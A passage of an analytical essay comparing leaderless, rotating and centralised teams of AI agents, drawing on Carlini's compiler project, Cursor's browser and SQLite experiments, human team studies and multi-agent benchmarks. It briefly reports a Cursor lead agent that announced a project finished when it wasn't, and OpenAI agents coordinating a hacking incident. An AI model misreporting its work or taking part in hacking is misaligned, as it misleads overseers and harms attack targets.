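The average is the same each time, so the choice depends on how much damage a bad round does and whether anyone can undo it. If the team can recover from up to five bad rounds, rotation always succeeds, while one draw fails 20% of the time. A vague brief for the news agent is recoverable, because the next leader can write a better one. If a single bad round ruins the job, rotation always fails, while one draw still succeeds 80% of the time. A leader could ruin the job in one round if it can delete the team's only copy of the data or send the investor a wrong figure.

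Many cases fall between these two. Suppose one uncorrected bad round ruins the job, but the next leader repairs a bad round with probability $q$, independently each time. Rotation then succeeds with probability $q^4$, which is higher than 0.80 only if

$$q > 0.80^{1/4} \approx 0.95.$$

Even a next leader that repairs nine bad rounds out of ten isn't good enough, since the chance of repairing all four is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The calculation also assumes that another agent checks round 20. Without that check, the bad agent has a one-in-five chance of leading the last round and writing the final answer, the same as its chance of being picked in a single draw.

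Rotation also takes more work. Each of the five agents has to know the plan and read the workers' reports from every round, so the team does about five times as much of this reading as it would under one permanent leader. If each agent leads for four rounds in a row, instead of the leader changing every round, the number of handovers falls from 19 to four. But the bad agent's four rounds then come together, and a mistake in the first may go uncorrected for three more. If tests identify the bad agent before the work begins, the builder can leave it out of the rotation.

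## The case for teams without a leader

A flat team has no leader, not even a rotating one, so its members need another way to divide the work and settle on an answer. They can discuss the problem and then vote, which suits a question with one answer, such as the merger's effect on revenue. They can also take tasks from a shared list, which suits a large project with many separate parts, such as writing a program.

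### Discussion and a majority vote

Suppose the filings, news and operations agents work on the merger question as equals. Each still has its own sources, but all three know the whole question.

1. Each agent does its research and posts what it found. The filings agent posts combined sales of \$650 million, the news agent a forced sale that would remove \$60 million, and the operations agent \$30 million in lost orders.
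2. Each agent reads the other two posts and makes an estimate. The filings and news agents subtract both losses and get \$560 million. The operations agent can see in its data that \$10 million of the lost orders fall in the division the company has to sell, so it posts \$570 million and explains the difference.
3. The agents read these estimates and may change their own. The filings agent accepts the explanation, but the news agent doesn't.
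4. After a fixed number of rounds, or once no agent changes its estimate, the software counts the estimates as votes. The team answers \$570 million, by two votes to one.

The leader in the earlier example had to suspect a double deduction and then use another round to ask about it. Here the operations agent corrected the figure as soon as it read the news agent's post, because it already had the customer data. One of the main arguments for flat teams is that an agent can use what it knows immediately, without waiting for a leader to ask.

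A vote also limits the damage that one agent can do. Take the five voters from the election example, who were each right 80% of the time and reached a correct majority 94% of the time. Suppose one of the five always votes for a wrong answer. The other four then have to supply at least three correct votes, which they do with probability

$$4 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2 + 0.8^4 \approx 0.82.$$

If an agent that is always wrong leads the team and decides alone, the team will always be wrong. Having the agents vote instead gives some protection, but less than it would if they voted independently, which they no longer do once they have discussed the question.

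Discussion also takes more work as the team grows, since every agent has to read all the others' posts. The vote may produce no majority if every agent has a different figure, and it gives an expert's answer no more weight than anyone else's.

### Tasks that agents claim for themselves

An Anthropic researcher tried a shared task list on a large scale in early 2026. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes sixteen Claude agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Each agent had its own copy of the code, and Git, a program that keeps track of changes to files, held the shared copy. The agents worked in a loop:

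1. An agent picks a task and creates a text file named after it in a shared folder. The file is a lock, which marks the task as taken.
2. If two agents claim the same task, Git forces the second one to pick another.
3. The agent does the work, fetches any changes the others have made, merges them with its own and sends the result to the shared copy.
4. It removes the lock. The software then starts a new session with an empty context, and the loop begins again.

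The agents could not message one another. They followed one another's work through the locks, the code and the progress notes that Carlini had instructed them to keep. No agent managed the project's overall goals, and each agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem.

If one of these agents stops working, the other fifteen can carry on, so the team loses one sixteenth of its labour. Carlini once saw an agent stop itself by accidentally shutting down the loop that was running it. However, an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave its lock in place, and the others will then avoid that task. A builder can prevent this by having locks expire after a set time.

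### Queues at the leader

A task list also saves agents from waiting for a leader. If a worker needs $T$ minutes for a task and the leader spends $r$ minutes assigning and checking it, the leader can keep at most

$$\frac{T}{r}$$

workers busy. With 30-minute tasks and two minutes of the leader's time for each, the limit is fifteen workers. A sixteenth would only make the queue longer.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an "integrator" agent that checked the quality of all the workers' code and merged it. Work piled up because there were so many workers and only one integrator. Changing the integrator's instructions didn't help, so Cursor removed the role and let the workers merge their own changes.

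### What sixteen equal agents built

Carlini's agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under \$20,000. It could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, who compared it to "a competent textbook implementation". But the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC, an established compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. The agents also frequently broke existing features when they added new ones.

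The agents worked well in parallel as long as the project offered many separate tasks. At first, each could pick a different failing test. When nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one.

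Carlini got the agents making progress again by dividing the task himself. He wrote a test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel then failed to run, the new compiler had miscompiled at least one of its files. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation and criticising the design, so a person did much of what a leader would have done. The project is good evidence that agents can manage without a leader when somebody has already split the work into separate pieces and written tests to check them. It doesn't show that a flat team can divide the work well by itself, and without a comparison to a team with a leader, nobody knows whether a leader would have produced a better compiler.

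### Why Cursor gave up on equal agents

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* recounts that Cursor also began with equal agents. The agents used a single shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and update their status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents kept the lock too long or forgot to release it, while others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents ended up doing the work of two or three.

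The agents still had to queue, for the file instead of the leader, so the earlier arithmetic applies here too. If an agent holds the lock for $h$ minutes of a $T$-minute task, the team can do at most the work of $T/h$ agents. We would expect a result of two or three if each agent held the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

Lin then let the agents read the file freely and had the system reject an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This made the system simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for a hard problem or a whole feature, and the project went for long periods without progress.

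Appointing a single leader didn't solve the problem either. Cursor's first design with separate roles had a planner, a lead agent, several workers and a judge that decided whether to continue. The team could work only as fast as its slowest worker. In the next design, the lead agent also did the planning. It had so many duties that it stopped workers for no reason, did their work itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

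The design Cursor kept has many leaders. A root planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to sub-planners, which can divide them further. Each worker does one task and reports to the planner that requested it. This system ran for a week without human help and wrote most of the browser, which still had many imperfections. Cursor's experience is therefore an argument against both putting one agent in charge of everything and putting no agent in charge.

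The two companies' reports seem to disagree about flat teams, but the teams worked under different conditions. Carlini's agents locked one task at a time, so an agent working on one part of the compiler didn't hold up the others, while Cursor's agents all had to lock the same file. Carlini's agents also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from and a clear way to tell when they had fixed each one. Because the companies used different models too, the reports can't show how much any one difference mattered.

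A later experiment at Cursor suggests that some of the trouble had little to do with leadership. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared the planner-and-worker system with an improved version. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the improved system answered between 73% and 85% of the test queries correctly, depending on the models, while the old one answered between 11% and 77% correctly.

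The old system had planners, but they duplicated one another's work. Running on Grok 4.5, it split the program into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, the database query language. It had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents made incompatible changes to the same file, before Cursor paused it within two hours. The improved system ended up with nine packages and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

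Many of the improvements would work in a flat team too. Agents recorded design decisions in shared documents, a neutral agent settled merge conflicts, and every new agent received a guide that earlier agents had written. Lin compares this to stigmergy, the way ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings rather than by communicating directly. Cursor never tested equal agents with these tools, so its early failure with a flat team doesn't show that one with these tools would fail.

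### Taking different roles without talking

Agents of equal rank often get in one another's way because they all make the same choice. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies this with a guessing game. Each agent proposes a number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

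Suppose ten agents each pick a number, and the numbers have to add up to 60. If they all start with 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all go up to 7, the total is 70, which is too high, and if they all go back to 5, it is too low again. They succeed if five of them move to 7 and the other five stay at 5. A leader could tell five agents to move, but without one, the agents have to make different choices on their own.

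In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1 agents, each additional agent reduced the team's odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, going from three agents to fifteen would multiply the odds by $0.92^{12}$, or about 0.37. More randomness in the agents' choices improved the odds, probably because the agents were less likely to all move together.

Riedl then gave each agent in groups of ten a persona, with an occupation and a personality, and told it to "think about what other agents might do". These agents took on stable roles that complemented one another, while agents with only the basic instructions showed little coordination. So a builder may be able to replace some of a leader's work with a sentence in the instructions. But the game is artificial, and Riedl designed it to study coordination, not to test whether a group does better than a single agent.

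### Wheels and circles

Psychologists compared centralised and flat groups of people long before AI agents existed. Leavitt's doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), built on the ideas of Alex Bavelas. Leavitt seated students in groups of five around a partitioned table, where they could communicate only by passing notes through the slots he chose to open. He tested four layouts, with five groups in each. In the wheel, four people could write only to the fifth, as in a centralised team. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. The other two layouts were a chain and a Y.

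Each student had a card with five of the same six symbols, and every card lacked a different one. The group had to find the one symbol that all the cards shared. In a group of $n$ people, it takes at least $n-1$ messages to bring the information to one person and another $n-1$ to send out the answer, which makes

$$2(n-1) = 8$$

for a group of five. This minimum is the same for all four layouts, so the wheel has no built-in advantage in the number of messages.

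The wheel is also slower than it could be. The four outer members can write to the centre at the same time, but the centre must then write four replies one after another, so the exchange takes five units of time, where one unit is the time a message takes. Leavitt calculated that five people with no restrictions on who may write to whom could finish in three units at best. But saving time takes more messages. One of his examples takes eight messages and five units of time, and another takes eleven messages and three units.

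The students didn't match this ideal. Circle groups were erratic and disorganised and sent many messages, although their members enjoyed the work. Wheel groups were better organised and needed few messages, but most of their members were less satisfied. The wheel's real advantage was that its members didn't have to work out who should collect the information, because only one person could.

Nobody had appointed the person at the centre as leader. The role came with the position, and the people at the edges became followers. A leader can also emerge among AI agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one of the OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident became a key coordinator and assigned tasks to other agents, which often delegated those tasks further.

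Leavitt's students only had to collect and compare symbols. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a later paper on the same kind of experiment, describes the design as free of the complexities found in large organisations. The simple design makes the effect of the layout easier to see, but it leaves out the hardest part of the merger question, deciding what to look for.

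### Hierarchy in working teams

*Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less able to keep working together (−0.11).

With a correlation of −0.08, hierarchy accounts for only $0.08^2$, or about 0.6%, of the variation in performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 47% of the more hierarchical half of teams would perform better than the typical team, compared with 53% of the less hierarchical half. The correlation also does not show that hierarchy causes worse performance, since a team that is doing badly may respond by putting someone in charge.

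Hierarchy was linked to more harm in teams whose members had different skills, and in teams where the ranking could change. The second result is a reason to be wary of rotating leaders in human teams. Greer and colleagues originally reported that changing membership also made hierarchy more harmful, but they withdrew this in a published correction. They had put one study in the wrong category, and after they moved it the effect was no longer statistically significant.

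"Hierarchy" can also mean several things. Bunderson, van der Vegt and colleagues (2016), in *Different views of hierarchy and why they matter*, studied 75 teams from a range of industries and distinguished unequal power from a clear chain of influence. In a hospital team with a clear chain, a senior surgeon can overrule a junior one, who can overrule a trainee, but not the reverse. Teams with a clear chain had less conflict and performed better, while teams that concentrated power in a few people, or had large differences in power, had more conflict and performed worse.

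A centralised team of AI agents has both features, because one leader holds all the power and everyone knows who overrules whom. The study therefore gives one reason for such a team and one against it. Cursor's tree of planners keeps the clear chain of command but spreads the power among more agents.

Some human teams share leadership among their members. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* (D'Innocenzo, Mathieu and Kukenberger, 2016) combined 50 results from 3,198 teams and found that teams with more shared leadership performed better. The link was weaker in classrooms and laboratories than in workplaces. Sharing leadership is different from having none, since several members still give direction.

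The three studies disagree about whether flat teams are at their best on complex tasks. One might expect them to be, because no single leader can fully understand such tasks.

| Study | Teams | Main finding | On more complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greer and colleagues | 13,914 | Hierarchy goes with slightly worse performance | No clear difference |
| Bunderson and colleagues | 75 | Unequal power hurts, a clear chain of influence helps | Unequal power hurts more |
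| D'Innocenzo and colleagues | 3,198 | Shared leadership goes with better performance | Shared leadership helps less |

### Which human causes could apply to AI agents

Greer and colleagues trace the harm of hierarchy to conflict between team members. Such conflict, like resentment of a leader, probably matters less among AI agents. Cursor's planners did undo one another's changes, but that was because they had different plans for the same files, and a shared record of decisions was a suitable remedy.

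The low satisfaction of the people at the edge of Leavitt's wheel has no obvious equivalent among AI agents either. Leavitt imagined replacing his students with "standardized automatons" and expected them to reach the theoretical minimum time without errors or complaints. AI agents come closer to this than people do because they can be identical and don't get bored. But they still make mistakes, and identical agents can all choose the same task, as Carlini's did with the Linux kernel.

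The trouble the circle groups had organising themselves is more likely to apply to AI agents, because it arises whenever equals have to decide who does what. Greer and colleagues also found that hierarchy was more useful when the task was ambiguous. Both engineering projects fit that finding. Carlini's agents did well without a leader as long as the next task was obvious from failing tests, but Cursor's agents made little progress when they had to decide for themselves which hard problem to take on.

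## Whether a leader improves the team's results

Neither Carlini nor Cursor changed a team's leadership while keeping everything else the same, so their projects can't show how much a leader adds. Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment that tries to measure this, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They gave the same tasks, tools and instructions to single agents and to teams in the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid layouts.

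### Six benchmarks and five layouts

The experiment used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine models took four of the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues count eight for the other two, because Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model worked alone and in all four kinds of team, which makes

$$4 \times 9 \times 5 + 2 \times 8 \times 5 = 260$$

combinations. A centralised team had a leader and three workers, and could work for up to five rounds. A flat team had three agents and three rounds of debate. The single agent got extra steps to make up for having no helpers.

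The table shows average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets. The decentralised figure for terminal tasks is the average of the individual models' results.

| Benchmark | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions (Finance Agent) | 0.349 | 0.631 (+80.8%) | 0.609 (+74.5%) |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.318 | 0.319 (+0.2%) | 0.347 (+9.2%) |
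| Workplace tasks (WorkBench) | 0.629 | 0.621 (−1.2%) | 0.664 (+5.6%) |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 0.568 | 0.282 (−50.3%) | 0.332 (−41.5%) |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.522 | 0.506 (−3.1%) | 0.494 (−5.4%) |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 0.344 | 0.278 (−19.2%) | 0.322 (−6%) |

Giving a team a leader instead of having its agents debate never changed the success rate by more than about five percentage points, while using a team instead of one agent changed it by as much as 29. Centralised teams did better than flat teams on the finance and software benchmarks, and worse on the other four. Averaged over all six, one agent succeeded on 45.5% of tasks, centralised teams on 44.0% and flat teams on 46.1%.

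Flat teams gained almost as much as centralised teams in the finance result, which supporters of a leader would most like to cite. Independent teams, whose agents had no leader and never communicated, still did 57% better than one agent, which is about seven tenths of the centralised team's gain.

### Why teams gained in finance and lost in planning

Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the step-by-step records of the runs. The merger example comes from one of the finance questions, where a single agent had to go through the sources one after another. In the centralised team, each of the three workers could start without waiting for another's results.

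PlanCraft tasks take place in the game Minecraft, where each step usually depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A leader split this job among three workers: one researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third crafted the wall. Looking up a recipe is instant, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker was useful. The messages between the agents also used up part of a limited budget that a single agent could use for reasoning.

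These are two illustrative records, so Kim and colleagues also tried to measure how much the agents learned from one another. They generated ten lines of reasoning before the agents coordinated and ten afterwards, and used each set to estimate the chance of success, $p$. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is $p(1-p)$, and they defined the information gain as

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{before}}(1-p_{\text{before}})}{p_{\text{after}}(1-p_{\text{after}})}.$$

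If the estimated probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is about 0.74 bits. Successful finance runs gained 1.4 bits on average, and failed ones gained 0.4. The correlation between information gain and the benefit of using a team was 0.71 in finance but only 0.18 in planning, where it could easily be due to chance.

This fits the explanation, but the measure has a flaw. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 also counts as a gain of 0.74 bits, because it makes the agents as certain of failure as an equal rise would make them of success.

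### Overhead with and without a leader

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as the extra work a team does compared with one agent:

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}}.$$

The reported overheads match the increase in turns over a single agent, which took 7.2 turns on average. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns, an overhead of 285%, and flat teams took 26.1, an overhead of 263%. Independent teams had an overhead of 58% and hybrid teams 515%. A leader therefore didn't save any work compared with three rounds of debate, at least in teams this small.

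The overhead may also make the comparison with single agents unfair. Kim and colleagues say they matched the reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that centralised teams achieved less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, despite almost equal success rates on the four benchmarks used for that calculation. Both can be true only if the 4,800 tokens leave out much of what the teams used. If so, some of the teams' gain in finance may come from extra computation. The comparison between centralised and flat teams is more reliable because their overheads were similar.

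### The threshold near 45%

A team has less to gain when one agent already does well, but it still has to pay for coordination. Kim and colleagues estimated where the cost overtakes the gain by fitting a regression to all 260 results. Let $z$ be a single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let $a$ be the logarithm of the team's size on a similar scale. The two terms that determine the threshold add

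$$(0.040 - 0.236z)\,a$$

to the predicted success. A larger team helps as long as the bracket is positive, which means that $z$ must be below $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%.

The threshold's exact position is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The −0.236 is also less certain than its original p-value of 0.004 suggests, because results from the same benchmark aren't independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.105.

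The paper still calls this saturation effect its most robust finding, because the coefficient for a single agent's success rate remained significant. But that coefficient is positive, which only means that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The evidence for diminishing returns is the −0.236 figure.

On the benchmark averages, the threshold correctly predicts whether a centralised team beats one agent in five cases out of six. The exception is terminal tasks, where one agent succeeded only 34% of the time and a centralised team still did worse. For flat teams, the threshold is right in four cases.

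Results for individual models look more favourable. On software repair, GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 tasks alone and seven under a leader, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 14 to 11. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and terminal tasks. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, though, because a model that has bad luck on 20 tasks will probably do better next time, whether it works in a team or not. A builder could avoid this by measuring the single agent on one set of tasks and then comparing it with the team on another set.

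### A rule for picking the layout

A builder can also use the same regression to choose a layout. The builder enters the number of tools, the model's general capability and the success rate of one agent, then picks the layout with the highest predicted success. This method gives a single agent for planning with four tools and a single-agent success rate of 57%, a centralised team for financial analysis with five tools and a rate of 35%, and a flat team for office work with 16 tools and a rate of 63%.

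The rule picked the best layout for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's capability alone and 20% for random choice. However, the held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. The best layout depends so much on the benchmark that remembering which layout did best on each one might work almost as well.

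Kim and colleagues also tried the rule on three newer models, using the web research benchmark. It wrongly selected the hybrid layout every time.

| Model | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid, predicted | Hybrid, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

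The predictions are identical because all three models have the same capability score, 75, which is above the range of 42 to 71 used to fit the regression. The rule is therefore a poor guide for current models, at least until someone refits it. In the actual results, centralised and flat teams both beat one agent with all three models, and their averages were almost equal, at 0.467 and 0.460.

### What "error amplification" measures

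Kim and colleagues give an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for flat teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These numbers can't be ratios of error rates, because single agents failed on about 53% of tasks in the calculation behind them, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. So they aren't evidence that a leader prevents three quarters of the errors that unsupervised agents make.

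The numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in the records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues define a separate measure for failed tasks,

$$A = \frac{\text{team's error rate}}{\text{single agent's error rate}},$$

and put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams, for example, succeeded 37.0% of the time and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio is $0.630/0.534 \approx 1.18$.

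The error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 also do little to explain the results. In the regression, error amplification has a coefficient of 0.014 with a p-value of 0.66. Its interaction with a single agent's success rate is significant, but every run with the same layout received the same amplification figure. Because there are only five different values, the regression can hardly separate the effect of error amplification from that of overhead or any other difference between the layouts.

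The evidence that leaders catch mistakes is more direct. Agents contradicted themselves 12.3% to 18.7% of the time at baseline, compared with 9.1% in centralised teams and 11.5% in flat ones. Misunderstandings between agents and similar coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% with a leader and 3.2% without one. Both kinds of team reduced accumulated calculation errors to 18.3%. A leader seems to catch mistakes slightly better than a debate does, but this didn't give centralised teams a higher success rate overall.

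### Small samples and untuned leaders

The software and terminal benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so the 95% confidence interval for one model in one layout typically extends about 20 percentage points either way. The averages cover nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which gives 180 attempts per layout on each benchmark. On software repair, centralised teams solved 91 tasks and flat teams 89. On terminal tasks, single agents solved 62 and centralised teams 50, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for seven of that 12-task difference, solving nine as a single agent and two in a centralised team.

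Kim and colleagues also used the same instructions for every layout. This helps isolate the effect of the layout, but it may put leaders at a disadvantage. Anthropic's lead agent improved a great deal after engineers rewrote its instructions, and a leader has more to get wrong than a debater does. The main results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at leading. They may also need less help, since more of them would pass the 45% threshold alone.

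### Flat and hierarchical teams on short questions

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) takes its team designs from research on human teams. In flat teams of three, five or seven, each agent answered a question independently, then the team discussed it and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions to three subordinates, or to two managers with two subordinates each. The leader made the final decision and could overrule the majority.

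Muralidharan and colleagues ran four open models with seven to eight billion parameters on two common-sense tests, a social reasoning test and a test of recognising hateful posts. Flat teams were more accurate than teams with a leader in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, and by an average of 5.26 percentage points overall (p = 0.019). The difference was statistically significant on the two common-sense tests, but not on the other two.

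The size of the gap is unclear, because the accuracies listed for individual models imply an average gap of 8.2 points. Its direction is more reliable and has a simple explanation. Short multiple-choice questions don't need to be divided into subtasks, so a leader can't contribute much to the plan, and a leader that overrules the majority loses the benefit of several independent answers. Overruling the majority is more likely to do harm when the leader is a small model that's no better than its subordinates.

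### Deciding when to end a discussion

A leader can also contribute without dividing the task, by deciding whether a discussion should continue. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) tested this role separately. Three agents first answered a question independently, and every kind of leadership started from those same answers, so any later difference had to come from the discussion.

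Kwak compared a flat discussion with three sets of rules for running one, each based on a theory of human leadership. "Transactional" control accepts an answer or asks for a revision. "Transformational" control gives the agents a common goal but assigns them different lines of reasoning. "Situational" control reopens the question when the agents disagree, or when they agree for conflicting reasons, and closes it once two of the three agents agree.

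Reopening a discussion can correct a wrong majority, but it can also spoil a right one. If the first majority is wrong with probability $w$, the discussion repairs a share $r$ of the wrong majorities and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, then it improves accuracy by

$$wr - (1-w)b.$$

Across three models and four sets of questions, the majority answer in the first vote was wrong about 29.5% of the time. Situational control, in which a leader controlled the discussion, corrected 14.0% of the wrong majorities and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong, for a gain of 1.2 percentage points over keeping the first vote. Flat discussion corrected 7.5% and made 2.1% wrong, for a gain of 0.7 points, about half a point less on average than with a leader in control.

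In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, none of the three controllers did significantly better than flat discussion. The exception was Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where accuracy was 51.3% under situational control and 43.3% without it. The agents' first majority answer was wrong more than half the time there, and flat discussion corrected almost none of the errors. On hard mathematics problems, Gemma 4 agents reached 94.4% in flat discussion but 85.6% under situational control, because they were already good at correcting one another.

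Kwak also tried a language model that coordinated the agents in its own words, without fixed rules. This is closer to how most leaders work, and it did worse. With Gemma 4, it reduced accuracy on all four sets of questions by 5.7 to 8.3 points compared with the first vote. The agents in these experiments all saw the same question and had no private information, so a leader that compares different reports, as the one in the merger team does, could still help. But the results suggest that a builder shouldn't let a leader reopen a discussion without a good reason.

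### When the leader uses too many tokens

A leader that writes long plans and reads long reports can use more resources than it saves. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, put the limit for the leader's share at about 15% of a team's tokens. They tested three business workflows: processing documents, reviewing compliance with regulations and sorting incident reports. The team could do the parts of a workflow one after another, do them all at once, or give groups of related parts to leaders below the main one.

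Suppose the three workers in the merger team would use 100,000 tokens without a leader. A leader that uses 15,000 saves tokens only if its briefs let the workers finish with fewer than 85,000, for example by preventing two of them from searching the same filings. A leader that saves no tokens may still be worth having if it improves the answer, but the builder then has to decide how many extra tokens the improvement is worth.

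The workshop abstract of *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* describes the 15% as the point beyond which coordination overhead erodes the advantage of hierarchical planning, while the slides say the overhead erases it. The figure comes from three workflows and is not a general law. It also can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' 285%, which counts the whole team's extra turns and not just the leader's share.

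Paul and Nandy got better results by choosing how to organize the work for each request. Their software checks which parts of the work depend on one another, which takes less than 1% of the response time and doesn't need a language model. Compared with always doing one part after another, this reduced costs by 28% to 42%, and quality fell by less than one percentage point. But when the parts were fully independent, running them all at once was fastest. A program that identifies dependencies may therefore replace some of a leader's planning.

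### Comparisons from 2026

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The teams analysed data, fixed bugs in a program and extended a software library, with ten runs for each combination of task, model and team design. Teams in which a leader assigned all the work scored 70% on average and flat teams scored 74%, which is no real difference given standard errors of four or five points.

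Their own design, LATTE, scored 80%. It keeps a leader but gives part of the leader's job to the workers. The leader draws up a graph showing which subtasks have to wait for others. A worker can add a subtask it discovers, and an idle worker can claim any subtask that's ready. Only the leader can take work away from a stalled agent, order an extra check or force a subtask to close. In the merger team, the news agent could add "calculate sales without the division" as soon as it learned of the forced sale, and the filings agent could claim it without waiting for the next round.

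The clearest improvement was in extending the library, where LATTE scored 40% and the ordinary leader's team scored 23%. Mieczkowski and colleagues also tested a version in which the leader made a plan at the start that nobody could change. On average, LATTE used little more than half as many tokens as this version, which used the second fewest. Being able to revise the plan during the work may therefore matter more than having a leader. Cursor's experience also suggests this, since its planners did better once they shared a record of their decisions.

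Two other experiments tried to separate the benefit of a team from the benefit of extra computation, and reached opposite conclusions. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same seven-billion-parameter model. Automatic searches, each allowed the same number of calls to the model, improved the instructions for the single agent and the team.

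On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. On an online shopping test the team did worse, scoring 0.185 against the single agent's 0.245, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Dylan and colleagues suggest that a small model may not be able to play three roles well enough for dividing the work to help.

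*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives better evidence that a leader improves results. A team with a trained orchestrator averaged 51.5 over eight benchmarks, while the best single agent scored 39.2. When that agent revised its answer three times, it used 14,100 tokens, close to the team's 14,600, but its score rose only to 42.4. Extra tokens alone explain about a quarter of the team's lead. Training the orchestrator probably explains some of the rest, as it did for the leaders that Estornell and colleagues trained. Choosing different workers for different tasks may also contribute.

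Experiments with still newer models don't fill this gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, runs teams of Claude models up to Mythos Preview. It studies whether agents that behave as their developer intends when alone still do so in a team, not whether a leader helps them solve problems.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these comparisons changes only the way a team gets its leader. To do that, an experimenter would draw every team from one pool of agents with different strengths, and give each team the same tasks and the same token limit. Tokens used for an election or a selector would count towards the limit. The table shows what the experimenter could then learn by comparing pairs of results.

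| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Flat team and one agent | The benefit of a team |
| Leader drawn by lot and flat team | The benefit of having any leader |
| Leader appointed after tests and leader drawn by lot | The benefit of testing the candidates |
| Selector and appointed leader | The benefit of reading the problem first |
| Elected leader and appointed leader | The benefit of the agents' own judgement |
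| Rotation and one draw by lot | The benefit of changing leaders during the work |

The pool needs candidates that differ as leaders. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) reports large differences between models in this role. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80% for the structure of its plans, but only 30% of its tasks succeeded, so testing only planning could lead to choosing the wrong leader. It would be better to try each candidate with several random sets of workers, as Weidmann and colleagues did with human managers. The experimenter should also put equal effort into tuning the instructions for each kind of team, and include both tasks that divide easily and tasks that must be done in order.

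Most of all, the experiment needs many more tasks. Suppose two kinds of team get different results on a share $d$ of the tasks, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ in their success rates at the usual 5% level. The number of tasks required is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

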